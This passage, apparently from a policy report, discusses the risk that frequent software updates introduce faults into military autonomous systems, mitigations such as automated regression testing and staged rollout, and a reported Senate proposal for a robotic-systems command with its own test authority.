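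Frequent updates also make it more likely that an undetected fault will enter service. If each update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing one, 20 updates have a 64 per cent chance of introducing at least one. Engineers can reduce this risk without slowing every update by running the regression tests automatically, installing a new version on a few aircraft first, and going back to the old one if it performs badly. Annett and Giordano warn that the pace of operations tempts forces to skip this kind of continuing evaluation altogether.

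Congress is also considering who should do the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority. The command would then help to decide when new systems had been tested enough, while also being under pressure to field them quickly.
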